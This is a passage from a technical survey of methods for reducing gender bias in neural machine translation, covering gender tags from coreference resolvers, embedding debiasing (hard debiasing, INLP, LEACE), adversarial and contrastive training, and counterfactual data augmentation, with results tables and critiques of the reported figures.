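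| Lithuanian (3.6 million) | 38.0% | 52.8% | 47.2% | 43.4% |

The paper's main result, an improvement of up to 25.8 points, is for French with AllenNLP labels. A University of Latvia thesis on the same method, *Dzimtes stereotipu mazināšana mašīntulkošanā*, gives 32.9 points, which matches the French result with correct labels. The smaller figure better indicates what a user without their own labels would have gained. Across the six systems, AllenNLP's labels produced 60% to 81% of the gain from correct labels.

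With correct labels, German accuracy comes close to WinoMT's practical ceiling of about 94%. The Latvian results are much lower, partly because of how the test is scored. The Tilde system's precision and recall figures imply that WinoMT's software found neither a masculine nor a feminine form in about a quarter of the translations, and each of those counts as an error unless the person's gender was neutral. Still, correct labels raised the share of women that the system translated as women from 19.8% to 49.5%. With the smaller public data, the share rose from 13.2% to 29.7%, so more training data seems to make the labels more effective.

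The two gap measures behaved differently from each other.

| Target language | ΔG, baseline | ΔG, correct | ΔG, AllenNLP | ΔS, baseline | ΔS, correct | ΔS, AllenNLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 10.2 | −4.7 | −2.0 | 14.4 | 1.7 | 11.1 |
| French | 29.8 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 11.8 | 2.8 | 10.1 |
| Russian | 37.7 | 10.6 | 17.0 | 14.1 | 14.0 | 15.2 |
| Latvian, Tilde data | 27.9 | 4.8 | 10.8 | 16.6 | 18.2 | 23.1 |
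| Latvian, public data | 26.0 | 15.9 | 18.1 | 9.6 | 10.3 | 18.6 |
| Lithuanian | 32.6 | 15.2 | 17.7 | 6.5 | 4.0 | 5.1 |

Both correct and predicted labels reduced the gap between men and women in every language. The gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences (ΔS) nearly vanished in German and French with correct labels, but mostly returned with AllenNLP's predicted labels. In Latvian, it ended up larger than in the baseline. However, a strong masculine default keeps ΔS low, so the Latvian baseline may have been just as stereotyped despite its smaller gap. The comparison between correct and predicted labels is more reliable in German and French, where both kinds of label gave fairly similar ratios of masculine to feminine forms.

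The effect on BLEU depends on where the labels come from. With labels copied from the reference translations, scores on general news text rose by between 1.8 points (Lithuanian) and 4.5 points (Russian). That gain is not achievable in practice, because the labels reveal part of the answer, including hints about which noun the reference uses. With every label set to U, scores stayed within 0.4 points of the baseline, and only the Russian loss of 0.4 was statistically significant, so the training did little or no harm to ordinary translation. Neither test measures BLEU with labels from a resolver, which would include mistakes.

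### When one person's tag changes another person

WinoMT checks only the person the pronoun refers to, so a system could score well by giving both people in the sentence the same gender. *Neural Machine Translation Doesn't Translate Gender Coreference Right Unless You Make It* (Saunders, Sallis and Byrne, 2020) tested whether this happens.

Their example is "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." They put a feminine tag directly after "developer" and looked at what happened to the designer, whose gender the sentence leaves open. Their measure, L2, is the percentage of sentences in which the second person's gender in the translation matches the label of the first. Some matches will happen by chance or by stereotype, so the informative number is the change from the unmodified system:

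$$\Delta L2 = L2_{\text{fine-tuned}} - L2_{\text{baseline}}$$

If a tag affects only its own word, ΔL2 should be about zero.

They fine-tuned existing English-German and English-Spanish systems on small sets of artificial sentences, whereas Stafanovičs and colleagues trained new systems from scratch. They also varied how the artificial sentences used tags. In the table, (F) and (M) stand for the tags, and the test sentences have correct tags wherever the training sentences had them.

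| Fine-tuning sentences | German accuracy | German ΔL2 | Spanish accuracy | Spanish ΔL2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 60.1% | – | 49.6% | – |
| "the trainer finished her work" | 82.3% | 27.4 | 66.3% | 29.7 |
| "the trainer (F) finished her work" | 81.7% | 26.6 | 69.0% | 26.4 |
| "the trainer (F) finished the work" | 84.1% | 24.2 | 70.9% | 13.2 |
| "the trainer (F) and the choreographer (M) finished the work" | 77.4% | 1.1 | 80.6% | 0.3 |
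| "the trainer (F), the choreographer (M)" | 80.6% | 2.0 | 83.1% | 8.7 |

All five methods do well on accuracy, but after fine-tuning on sentences about one person, the systems applied one person's gender to everyone in a sentence. With the first two of these fine-tuning sets, the gender given to the other person matched the pronoun more often than the gender given to the person it referred to. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the systems had learned to apply the gender to whoever was mentioned first, which is the wrong person in about two thirds of the WinoMT sentences.

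Adding a second person of a different gender to the training sentences almost eliminated the problem. Compared with the one-person sets, this also made accuracy much higher in Spanish but lowered it by a few points in German, which seems an acceptable loss. BLEU stayed within 0.3 points of the baseline throughout because the researchers let the fine-tuned systems change only the gender of words in the original translation.

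Stafanovičs and colleagues report no results for the second person, so some of their gain in accuracy could come from the same side effect. Their training data should make this less likely, since real sentences contain words with many different labels.

Later systems have the same problem, which Lee, Koh and colleagues (2024) call "gender interference" in *Fine-grained Gender Control in Machine Translation with Large Language Models*. When they used a different fine-tuning method on NLLB-200, a multilingual NMT system, Spanish accuracy for the person with the pronoun rose from 72.0% to 91.2%. The share of sentences in which the other person had the opposite gender fell from 34.0% to 3.0%. They also found interference in Llama 2 and ChatGPT 3.5, and stating both people's genders gave the best balance.

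### A gender-neutral tag

Stafanovičs and colleagues acknowledge that their labels do not cover non-binary people. Their N label means grammatically neuter, like the German word for "roof". Saunders and colleagues tried adding a tag for gender-neutral forms, but German and Spanish have no settled neutral forms for most job titles. Some Spanish speakers use the endings "-e" or "-x" in place of "-o" and "-a", but usage differs between groups and changes over time.

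The researchers used placeholders to avoid this problem. The neutral version of "el entrenador" (the trainer) became "DEF entrenadorW_END", in which "DEF" stands for a neutral article and "W_END" for a neutral ending. In principle, a later step could replace these with whichever forms a person prefers. The researchers added neutral sentences to each fine-tuning set and tested the systems on 1,826 WinoMT sentences rewritten with "they", "them" or "their".

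The unmodified systems scored 2.7% in German and 4.2% in Spanish, and scored above zero only because some sentences contain words such as "someone". The best Spanish system, fine-tuned on bare pairs of tagged job titles, reached 56.5% with a ΔL2 of just 0.7. The best German system, fine-tuned on one-person sentences with both a tag and "their", reached only 27.3%. Its ΔL2 was 28.2, so it often made the second person neutral as well.

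The low scores are unsurprising because the systems had never seen neutral forms of most job titles in the test. The experiment shows that, at least in Spanish, a system can learn a new kind of ending from a tag and very little data, but the output was far from usable. Later work has moved to endings that people have actually proposed. *Enhancing Gender-Inclusive Machine Translation with Neomorphemes and Large Language Models* (2024) studies these in translation from English to Italian and warns that LLMs may struggle to produce them because the forms are not fixed and the models split words into pieces.

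### The resolver's own stereotypes

Like a translation system, a resolver may link "she" to the nurse because nurses are usually women. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, tested the neural design that AllenNLP's resolver uses. On sentences that require world knowledge to interpret, it had an F1 score of 76.0 when the correct link fitted the stereotype and 49.4 when it didn't. These sentences come from WinoBias, which makes up most of WinoMT.

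Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tested the design behind the Hugging Face tool in an independent paper also called *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*. The design's accuracy on female pronouns was 50.8% in ordinary sentences and 36.7% in those where the stereotype pointed to the wrong person. It linked "they" to the person with the job title only 36% of the time, so a resolver like this could rarely supply a neutral tag. It linked male pronouns to that person 87% of the time, although that was the correct answer in only half the cases for both kinds of pronoun.

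Some arithmetic with made-up numbers shows how a resolver's bias reaches the translation. Suppose a translation system gets 90% of people right when it has the correct label, whatever their job. Without one, it gets 75% right in stereotypical sentences and 45% in anti-stereotypical ones. If the resolver labels the right person in 85% of the stereotypical sentences and 65% of the others, overall accuracy is:

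$$\text{stereotypical: } 0.85 \times 0.90 + 0.15 \times 0.75 \approx 0.88$$

$$\text{anti-stereotypical: } 0.65 \times 0.90 + 0.35 \times 0.45 \approx 0.74$$

The gap is about 14 points, though the translation system shows no gap when its labels are correct. The German and French results above look similar.

Developers can replace or repair a separate resolver without retraining the translation system. Replacing Hugging Face's resolver with AllenNLP's raised French accuracy by 6.6 points. Zhao and colleagues reduced their resolver's gap from 26.6 points to 1.1, mainly by retraining it on gender-swapped text with less biased word vectors, although its average score barely changed.

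RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, did equally well on stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences when Saunders and colleagues used it to label WinoMT automatically. Its labels agreed with the human ones in 84% of sentences. With these labels, the system trained on two-person sentences scored 77.7% in Spanish, against 80.6% with correct labels. In German, unexpectedly, the automatic labels did slightly better than the correct ones. This version of RoBERTa had extra training on puzzles of the same type as the WinoMT sentences, each with a single pronoun to resolve, so it might do worse on ordinary text.

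Newer models do not necessarily resolve pronouns more fairly. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found that Llama 3 8B, a small LLM, still linked pronouns to jobs along stereotypical lines in WinoBias. Asking it to reason step by step reduced the bias but did not change its direction. Replacing the translation system with an LLM may not remove the need for gender labels either, since Manna and colleagues found in 2026 that decoder-only models do not generally beat encoder-decoder systems on WinoMT accuracy.

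Another option is to train the translation system itself to resolve pronouns. *Evaluating and Improving the Coreference Capabilities of Machine Translation Models* (2023) reports that fine-tuning for this purpose improved gender accuracy in every language tested except Arabic, and cut both ΔG and ΔS by 5 to 6 points on average. This removes the need for a separate resolver, but users have no label to correct when the system is wrong.

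A coreference resolver can't determine the secretary's gender in "The secretary asked for details" because the sentence has no pronoun, so someone has to supply the gender label. When Saunders and colleagues removed the tags from the test sentences, the system trained on two-person sentences scored 57.5% in German and 47.9% in Spanish, slightly worse than before fine-tuning.

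## Removing gender associations from the model's internal representations

Tags, prefixes and context give a translation system extra information, whereas other methods remove information it already has. If a system writes "Arzt" for a female doctor partly because its internal vector for "doctor" lies on the masculine side, moving that vector midway between masculine and feminine might give the pronoun more influence. Researchers first tried this on vectors for single words and later on vectors for whole sentences.

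### Word embeddings and the gender direction

A word embedding represents a word as a vector, usually a list of a few hundred numbers. Programs such as word2vec and GloVe compute these vectors from large amounts of text, based on which words occur near each other, so words with similar uses get similar vectors. The differences between vectors also reflect relationships between words. For example, subtracting the vector for "woman" from the vector for "man" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king".

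Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, found gender stereotypes in word vectors computed from Google News articles. The difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" was close to the difference between those for "computer programmer" and "homemaker". They generated 150 pairs of words that relate to each other roughly as "she" relates to "he", and asked ten American crowd workers to judge each pair. In 29 of the pairs, including "nurse" and "surgeon", at least five workers saw a gender stereotype.

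To measure these associations, Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten word pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each pair. They then computed the single direction that best summarises the ten differences. This gender direction is a vector *g* of length 1. The dot product *w · g* (multiply the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and add the results) is positive for words with feminine associations and negative for words with masculine ones. Among occupations, "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were the most feminine, and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" the most masculine.

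### Hard debiasing

Their remedy, hard debiasing, subtracts the part of a word's vector that lies along the gender direction:

$$w' = w - (w \cdot g)\,g$$

Suppose that vectors have only two coordinates. The first is gender, so *g* = (1, 0), and the second runs from work with machines (negative) to work with people (positive). If "nurse" is (0.6, 0.8), its dot product with *g* is 0.6, and

$$w' = (0.6,\ 0.8) - 0.6 \times (1,\ 0) = (0,\ 0.8)$$

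Rescaling this to length 1 gives (0, 1). If "mechanic" starts at (−0.6, −0.8), the same steps change it to (0, −1). Neither word now has a gender component. A further step adjusts pairs such as "he" and "she" so that they differ only along *g*, which makes every neutral word equally distant from both.

Words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen" and "father", are exempt from the subtraction because gender is part of their meaning. The method therefore needs a list of these words.

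### Debiased embeddings in an English-Spanish system

Escudé Font and Costa-jussà (2019) were the first to try debiased embeddings in translation, in *Equalizing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation with Word Embeddings Techniques*. An NMT system normally starts training with random word vectors, but they started theirs with GloVe vectors computed from its training data, 16.6 million English-Spanish sentence pairs from United Nations documents, Europarl, news and the web. They compared plain GloVe vectors, hard-debiased ones, and vectors from GN-GloVe, a version of GloVe that concentrates gender in a single coordinate, and tried each kind in the encoder, the decoder or both.

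The test sentences follow the pattern "I've known her for a long time, my friend works as an accounting clerk." The Spanish for "friend" should be "amiga" here, and "amigo" if the sentence has "him" instead of "her". Other versions replace the pronoun with "Mary" or "John". All the systems got at least 99.9% of the male versions right, so the table gives accuracy only for the female ones. The BLEU scores are from a separate set of 3,000 news sentences.

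| Starting vectors | Placed in | "Amiga" after "her" | "Amiga" after "Mary" | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (baseline) | – | 99.8% | 69.5% | 29.78 |
| Plain GloVe | Encoder | 2.6% | 0.0% | 30.21 |
| Plain GloVe | Decoder | 95.0% | 4.0% | 30.24 |
| Plain GloVe | Both | 100.0% | 90.0% | 30.62 |
| Hard-debiased | Encoder | 100.0% | 99.5% | 30.16 |
| Hard-debiased | Decoder | 12.0% | 0.0% | 30.09 |
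| Hard-debiased | Both | 99.9% | 100.0% | 29.95 |
| GN-GloVe | Encoder | 100.0% | 7.7% | 29.12 |
| GN-GloVe | Decoder | 97.2% | 51.8% | 30.13 |
| GN-GloVe | Both | 99.6% | 56.4% | 30.74 |

Escudé Font and Costa-jussà report an improvement of 30 percentage points, from 69.5% to 100% accuracy for "Mary", but plain GloVe vectors already account for 20 of those points. Accuracy for "her" had little room to improve because the baseline was right 99.8% of the time. The BLEU improvement of up to one point also comes mostly from using pretrained vectors, rather than from removing their gender associations.

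Hard-debiased vectors in the decoder alone reduced accuracy for "her" to 12%, and plain vectors in the encoder alone reduced it to 2.6%. Differences of nearly 100 points between such similar systems suggest that something other than removing gender had a large effect, perhaps chance differences between training runs. The vectors also kept changing during training, so the network could have relearned the old associations.

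The test is also narrow because it scores only the word "friend". When the friend was a refrigeration mechanic, most of the systems produced "amiga" followed by the masculine "mecánico". Only the system with GN-GloVe vectors in both the encoder and decoder produced "mecánica".

### Stereotypes that remain recoverable

Hard debiasing moves "nurse" and "mechanic" in the two-coordinate example to (0, 1) and (0, −1). This removes their gender components, but anyone who knows that nurses are usually women and mechanics usually men can still use the second coordinate to sort other jobs by gender.

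Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that this happens with real embeddings. They took the 500 most masculine and 500 most feminine words by the original measure, excluding words gendered by definition, and sorted them into two clusters without using gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original gender 99.9% of the time before hard debiasing and 92.5% after it. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and tested it on 4,000 others. Its accuracy fell only from 98.3% to 88.9% after hard debiasing, and was 96.5% with GN-GloVe vectors.

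Hard debiasing leaves most distances between neutral words almost unchanged. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Bolukbasi and colleagues had noticed this kind of "indirect bias" and estimated that gender accounted for 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball".

Some of this closeness is legitimate. Nurses and caregivers do similar work, and an embedding that separated them would be worse. The experiments therefore show that a translation system could use the remaining pattern, not that it will. Gonen and Goldberg worry most about programs that learn from one set of stereotyped words and generalise to others. A translation system might learn to treat an unfamiliar job title in this way.

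### INLP and LEACE

Later methods search for gender in the vectors instead of relying on ten hand-picked word pairs. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which works in rounds.

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors. A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total is above a threshold.
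2. Remove the direction that the classifier used from every vector, with the same kind of subtraction as in hard debiasing.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until no classifier does better than guessing.

After 35 rounds of INLP on GloVe vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy in telling masculine words from feminine ones dropped from 100% to 49.3%. Ten rounds of INLP, which searches for the directions to remove, reduced accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten directions defined by word pairs such as "woman" and "man" reduced it only to 80.7%. But a small neural network, which isn't limited to weighted sums, could still identify gender correctly 85.0% of the time after INLP.

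Each round also removes one dimension from the vectors, along with anything else that dimension encoded. In the two-coordinate example, INLP would remove everything that distinguishes a nurse from a mechanic. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single well-chosen projection keeps linear classifiers from predicting gender about as well as INLP's many rounds do, and changes the other relations between words less.

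*LEACE* (2023) explains mathematically why one step can be enough. A linear classifier scores each word by a weighted sum of the numbers in its vector, so a group's average score depends only on the group's average vector. If masculine and feminine words have the same average vector, they get the same average score, whatever weights the classifier uses. *LEACE* proves that, for a broad class of error measures, no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected error than a constant guess exactly when the two average vectors are equal. Its method, least-squares concept erasure, makes them equal with the smallest possible change to the word vectors. For two genders, this removes at most one direction.

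The guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear networks, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even a linear score can sometimes rank words by gender better than chance when the averages are equal.

### Bias in the vectors and bias in the output

Researchers call bias in a model's vectors intrinsic and bias in its output extrinsic. Hard debiasing, INLP and LEACE target intrinsic bias, but extrinsic bias affects the people who use translations.

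*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) compared bias in word embeddings with bias in the output of systems that use them, across several tasks and languages. It measured bias in the embeddings with WEAT (the Word Embedding Association Test), which can show, for example, whether words about careers are closer to male names than to female ones. WEAT scores correlated positively with bias in the output only in very restricted settings. In many cases there was no correlation, or a negative one.

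Some of this mismatch may come from measuring different things. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the comparison with both measures based on the same words, and found moderate to high correlations for pronoun resolution but little or none for hate speech detection. Even for pronouns, a WEAT score of zero corresponded to an F1 gap of around 10 points on WinoBias. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) reports that a strong correlation in earlier work disappeared when the intrinsic and extrinsic measures used different datasets. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) concludes in a review of this literature that a better intrinsic score can leave a model's behaviour unchanged, so testing whether debiased vectors improve translation requires examining the translations themselves.

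### Three methods in OPUS-MT

*Applying Intrinsic Debiasing on Downstream Tasks* (2024) tested hard debiasing, INLP and LEACE on OPUS-MT, a freely available encoder-decoder system, translating from English into German, Hebrew and Russian. The researchers changed the system's vectors after training, so it could not relearn the associations, unlike the system in the Spanish experiment, which could have. They measured gender accuracy on WinoMT's 1,584 anti-stereotypical sentences, such as those about female doctors. A system that always followed stereotypes would score 0% on these, and one that always used the masculine would score about 50%.

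A translation system has more than one table of word vectors. The encoder's input table contains the vectors for the source words. The decoder has an input table for the words it has already written and an output table for scoring candidates for the next word. Without debiasing, accuracy averaged 48.1% over the three languages. The figures below are the averages after debiasing, listed by which vectors each method changed.

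| Method | Encoder input changed | Decoder input changed | Decoder output changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard debiasing | 49.6% | 48.0% | 48.0% |
| INLP | 43.2% | 50.0% | 50.7% |
| LEACE | 43.4% | 53.8% | 53.8% |

At their best settings, hard debiasing gained 1.5 points, INLP 2.6 and LEACE 5.7. These improvements are small, and even LEACE's 53.8% is only slightly better than always choosing the masculine. When applied in the wrong place, INLP and LEACE made the system worse by almost five points.

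The researchers suggest that placement matters because INLP and LEACE hide gender only from linear methods. The encoder's input passes through many nonlinear layers, which might recover gender from what remains, as the small neural network did in the tests by Ravfogel and colleagues. No such layers follow the decoder's output. This explanation is plausible, though it better explains why the methods might fail in the encoder than why they do harm there. The paper attributes hard debiasing's opposite pattern to the method being nonlinear, but this is less convincing because hard debiasing's central step is a linear projection.

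Hard debiasing and LEACE lowered BLEU only slightly. With INLP, larger gains in gender accuracy came with larger losses in translation quality, probably because the method removes many directions.

### Words split into pieces

Embedding methods rely on each word having its own vector, but modern translation systems work with tokens, which can be whole words or pieces of words. A common word such as "nurse" may be a single token, while a rarer job title may be split into three or four. Each piece also appears in unrelated words, so changing its vector affects those words too.

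In the OPUS-MT experiments, debiasing every token in the vocabulary garbled the translations. Debiasing only the vectors of job titles gave better results, and the best results came from also excluding titles that the system splits into multiple tokens.

| Tokens changed | German | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | 45.6% | 41.0% |
| All job titles, including split ones | 60.9% | 48.3% | 41.0% |
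| Only job titles that are single tokens | 61.9% | 48.4% | 41.2% |

Each cell shows the best combination of method and vector table, but the figures apparently leave out LEACE, since the bottom row averages 50.5% and LEACE alone reached 53.8%. German gained 4.2 points, Hebrew 2.8 and Russian almost nothing. *Applying Intrinsic Debiasing on Downstream Tasks* relates this to the share of job titles that are single tokens, which is 83% in German, 65% in Hebrew and 59% in Russian. The gains follow the same order as the shares, but the Hebrew and Russian shares are too close to fully explain the two languages' different results.

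In *Exploring the Impact of Training Data Distribution and Subword Tokenization*, Eluz, Limisiewicz and colleagues (2023) collected masculine and feminine translations of 40 job titles from native speakers of German, Hebrew and Spanish. Translation systems split the feminine and anti-stereotypical forms into more tokens, and tended to translate words with more tokens less accurately. However, rare words are more likely to be split and harder to translate. Once Eluz and colleagues accounted for how often each form appeared in the training data, they found no significant effect of splitting. With only 45 to 67 pairs of forms per language, they could have missed a small effect.

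They also tried giving every job title its own token. This hardly improved the German results beyond what fine-tuning the embeddings on balanced sentences had already achieved, and it lowered the BLEU score by more than 2 points. The number of tokens in a job title therefore seems to be mostly a symptom of the title's rarity. Outsiders can still use it to estimate the gender balance of training data that a company hasn't published.

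### What a human reader found

Errors in WinoMT's software could have affected the automatic scores, so the OPUS-MT researchers checked the Hebrew translations by hand. They used hard debiasing on the encoder's input, the setting that changed the most sentences, though it changed only 184 of the 1,584. In those 184, the job title went from the wrong gender to the right one in 32% of cases, went from right to wrong in 3%, and kept the same gender in 65%.

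That comes to about 59 corrections and 6 new errors, a net gain of roughly 3.4 percentage points on the whole test, so the improvement is real but small. The check does not cover INLP, LEACE, or the other two languages.

In some of the remaining sentences, the method changed the other person's gender. In "The salesperson talked to the auditor because she was worried about the audit," it left the salesperson's form unchanged but made the auditor a woman. The researchers don't count this as a mistake because the sentence doesn't specify the auditor's gender. However, the method does affect more people than the accuracy score covers.

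### Training against an adversary

One can train the network to produce vectors that reveal less about gender, instead of editing finished vectors. In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Adversarial Learning*, Fleisig and Fellbaum (2022) fine-tuned T5, a pretrained encoder-decoder model, in this way for English-to-French and English-to-German translation. They used 100,000 sentence pairs per language, each with at least one gendered pronoun.

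During fine-tuning, a second network, the adversary, learns to predict gender from T5's vector for the sentence. Fleisig and Fellbaum tried two prediction targets. The first is the position of the sentence's vector along a gender direction computed from ten word pairs, as in hard debiasing. The second is 1 for a sentence with a feminine pronoun, −1 for one with a masculine pronoun and 0 for one with both.

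Let *L_P* be the translation model's loss (a measure of its errors) and *L_A* the adversary's. The gradient ∇ of a loss is the direction in which changing the translation model's parameters *W* increases that loss fastest. Ordinary training moves *W* a small step against ∇*L_P*. Here it moves against

$$\nabla_W L_P \;-\; \mathrm{proj}_{\nabla_W L_A} \nabla_W L_P \;-\; \alpha\, \nabla_W L_A$$

The first term improves the translations. The second removes any part of that improvement that would also change the adversary's loss, so that the model can't translate better by revealing gender. The third makes the adversary's predictions worse, with a strength set by α. If ∇*L_P* is (3, 4), ∇*L_A* is (1, 0) and α is 1, the result is (3, 4) − (3, 0) − (1, 0) = (−1, 4). A step in the opposite direction still improves translation through the second coordinate and increases the adversary's loss through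 the first.

Adversarial training that removed all gender information from the model's representations would seem to make gendered translation impossible, so Fleisig and Fellbaum masked the gendered pronouns in the source sentences during fine-tuning. With "she" and "he" hidden, most of the gender information the adversary can find comes from associations with other words, such as job titles. The pronouns are visible again when the finished system translates.

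| Language and system | BLEU | Gender accuracy | ΔG | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, baseline | 30.7 | 53.5% | 18.8 | 15.3 |
| French, gender direction | 29.2 | 64.9% | 2.7 | 9.0 |
| French, pronouns | 33.0 | 62.9% | 4.8 | 14.9 |
| German, baseline | 28.4 | 53.7% | 27.5 | 1.5 |
| German, gender direction | 31.5 | 72.7% | 2.4 | 7.3 |
| German, pronouns | 29.9 | 78.9% | 10.0 | 0.8 |

The paper's main claim is that the method reduced the disparity in "translation quality" between sentences about men and women by 86% and 91%. These are reductions in ΔG on WinoMT, from 18.8 to 2.7 in French (86%) and from 27.5 to 2.4 in German (91%). The abstract attributes each percentage to the wrong language. The term "quality" is also too broad, because ΔG concerns only the gender of one person's job title.

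A system with a small ΔG could still make many errors. The French system with a ΔG of 2.7 got more than a third of the sentences wrong. In German, the version that nearly closed the gap between men and women had a ΔS of 7.3 points, compared with 1.5 for the baseline, although the baseline's strong masculine default may have hidden its stereotypes.

The rise in accuracy is better evidence. Accuracy rose by 11 points in French and 25 in German, much more than anything in the OPUS-MT experiment, though these figures are for the full test set rather than the anti-stereotypical part. The BLEU changes are hard to interpret because the systems were trained for between one and three passes through the data. An early attempt at English to Czech, with about a tenth of the data, had problems with translation quality.

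### The gender that a translation needs

Most work on debiasing embeddings assumes that gender is irrelevant to the task. That is reasonable for a program that ranks job applications, but a program that translates "The mechanic said she was tired" into German needs gender to choose the feminine word for "mechanic". Removing all gender from its vectors would remove that information.

For example, the encoder's vector for "mechanic" in this sentence might have a gender coordinate of +0.4, the sum of −0.6 from the stereotype and +1.0 from the pronoun. Erasing gender sets the coordinate to 0, so the decoder uses its masculine default. A better method would remove only the −0.6, but a method that uses only the total can't separate it from the +1.0.

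Editing the encoder's input table avoids this problem in principle, because the vector for "mechanic" there doesn't yet contain anything from the pronoun. But INLP and LEACE did worst in this table, which suggests that this explanation is too simple. The difficulty on the target side is more basic. Hard debiasing exempts words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen", but in a language with grammatical gender these include most job titles, such as "Mechanikerin", the German for a female mechanic.

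*Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes SPLINCE, a newer method that erases a concept while preserving the vectors' covariance with the label the task requires. In translation, that label is often gender itself, and no method can remove the vectors' correlation with gender and also keep it. One would have to define the concept to erase as the job's gender stereotype. Researchers who edit LLM weights have since pursued a similar aim, removing stereotypes while keeping factual gender.

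The opposite approach is to strengthen the factual part until it outweighs the stereotype. Lee, Koh and colleagues (2023), in *Target-Agnostic Gender-Aware Contrastive Learning for Mitigating Bias in Multilingual Machine Translation*, suspected that systems get unambiguous sentences wrong because the encoder's vector for a word like "doctor" contains too little information from the pronoun. They collected English-German training pairs in which the English contained gendered words of only one gender, balanced the two groups, and fine-tuned multilingual systems with an additional contrastive loss:

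$$L_i = -\sum_{h^+} \log \frac{e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(h_i,\, h^+)/\tau}}{\sum_{h^*} e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(h_i,\, h^*)/\tau}}$$

Here *h_i* is the average of the encoder's vectors for one sentence, *h⁺* is the same average for a sentence of the same gender, *h\** is the average for a sentence of either gender, and τ is a constant. The loss falls when sentences of the same gender have similar vectors and sentences of different genders have dissimilar ones. This is nearly the opposite of adversarial training. The WinoMT results in the table are averaged over ten target languages. The BLEU scores are averaged over twelve and are for a variant based on word pieces.

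| System | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after | ΔS, before | ΔS, after | BLEU, before | BLEU, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMaLL-100 | 46.2% | 67.4% | 9.9 | 6.4 | 33.0 | 33.0 |
| M2M-100 | 49.7% | 71.4% | 18.2 | 7.3 | 35.5 | 34.9 |
| NLLB-200 | 61.7% | 78.2% | 24.5 | 6.1 | 40.5 | 40.0 |

Accuracy rose by 16 to 22 points, and BLEU fell by at most 0.6. Reliance on stereotypes fell in all three systems, although the method has no step for removing them. Most of the improvement came from the contrastive loss. In SMaLL-100, ordinary training on the same balanced sentences raised accuracy only to 52.0%, while the contrastive loss alone raised it to 63.5%.

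Further tests indicate that the change was in the encoder. The average distance between a job title's vectors in "He is ..." and "She is ..." grew from 0.19 to 0.59. Accuracy after fine-tuning on English-Turkish pairs was only 3.6 points lower on average than after fine-tuning on English-German ones. Turkish has no grammatical gender, so the decoder can't have learned any feminine forms from it. A SMaLL-100 system fine-tuned only on German also improved by about 20 points in the other languages.

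The method depends on having a gender cue to strengthen, and Lee and colleagues didn't test it on ambiguous sentences. It also assigns one gender to each training sentence, which could make a system more likely to give everyone in a sentence the same gender. The reported WinoMT scores would not show this problem.

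## Adding gender-swapped and gender-balanced training sentences

Word vectors and translation systems learn stereotypes from their training text, so another approach is to change that text. If it contains "he is an engineer" far more often than "she is an engineer", adding more sentences like the second should reduce the imbalance. Researchers have tried this with artificial sentences, made by swapping genders, and with real sentences about women.

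### Swapping genders in one language and in two

Counterfactual data augmentation copies every training sentence that contains a gendered word, reverses the gender in the copy, and trains the model on both versions. In English, a script can make most of these changes with a list of word pairs such as "he/she" and "mother/father".

A few English words, such as "her", need more care because they have more than one counterpart. For example, "I gave her the report, and her manager approved it" should become "I gave him the report, and his manager approved it." *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes a script that changes "her" to "him" after verbs such as "gave" or before words such as "tomorrow", and to "his" everywhere else.

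Translation is much harder, because every word that agrees with the person must change and the two sides of the pair must still match.

| Version | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Original | He is a German engineer. | Es un ingeniero alemán. |
| Correct swap | She is a German engineer. | Es una ingeniera alemana. |
| Wrong: only the Spanish noun changed | She is a German engineer. | Es un ingeniera alemán. |
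| Wrong: only the English changed | She is a German engineer. | Es un ingeniero alemán. |

The correct swap changes one word in English and three in Spanish. Changing only the noun produces ungrammatical Spanish. The last row is arguably worse. Both sentences are grammatical, but the pair teaches the system to translate "she" with a masculine noun, which is the error the extra data should correct.

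### Changing every word that agrees

*Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology* (Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues, 2019) presents a four-step method for swapping genders in languages like Spanish and Hebrew. The method handles one language at a time.

1. A parser finds each word's dictionary form, its grammatical tags and the word it depends on. In "El ingeniero alemán es muy experto" ("The German engineer is very skilled"), "el" and "alemán" depend on "ingeniero".
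2. A script changes the tag on "ingeniero" from masculine to feminine.
3. A statistical model infers which other tags have to change.
4. An inflection model writes the new forms, giving "La ingeniera alemana es muy experta".

The third step is the new part. The model, a Markov random field, assigns a probability to each possible sequence of tags *m*, given the tree of dependencies *T* and the parts of speech *p*:

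$$\Pr(m \mid T, p) \propto \prod_{(i,j,\ell) \in T} \phi_i(m_i)\; \psi(m_i, m_j \mid p_i, p_j, \ell)$$

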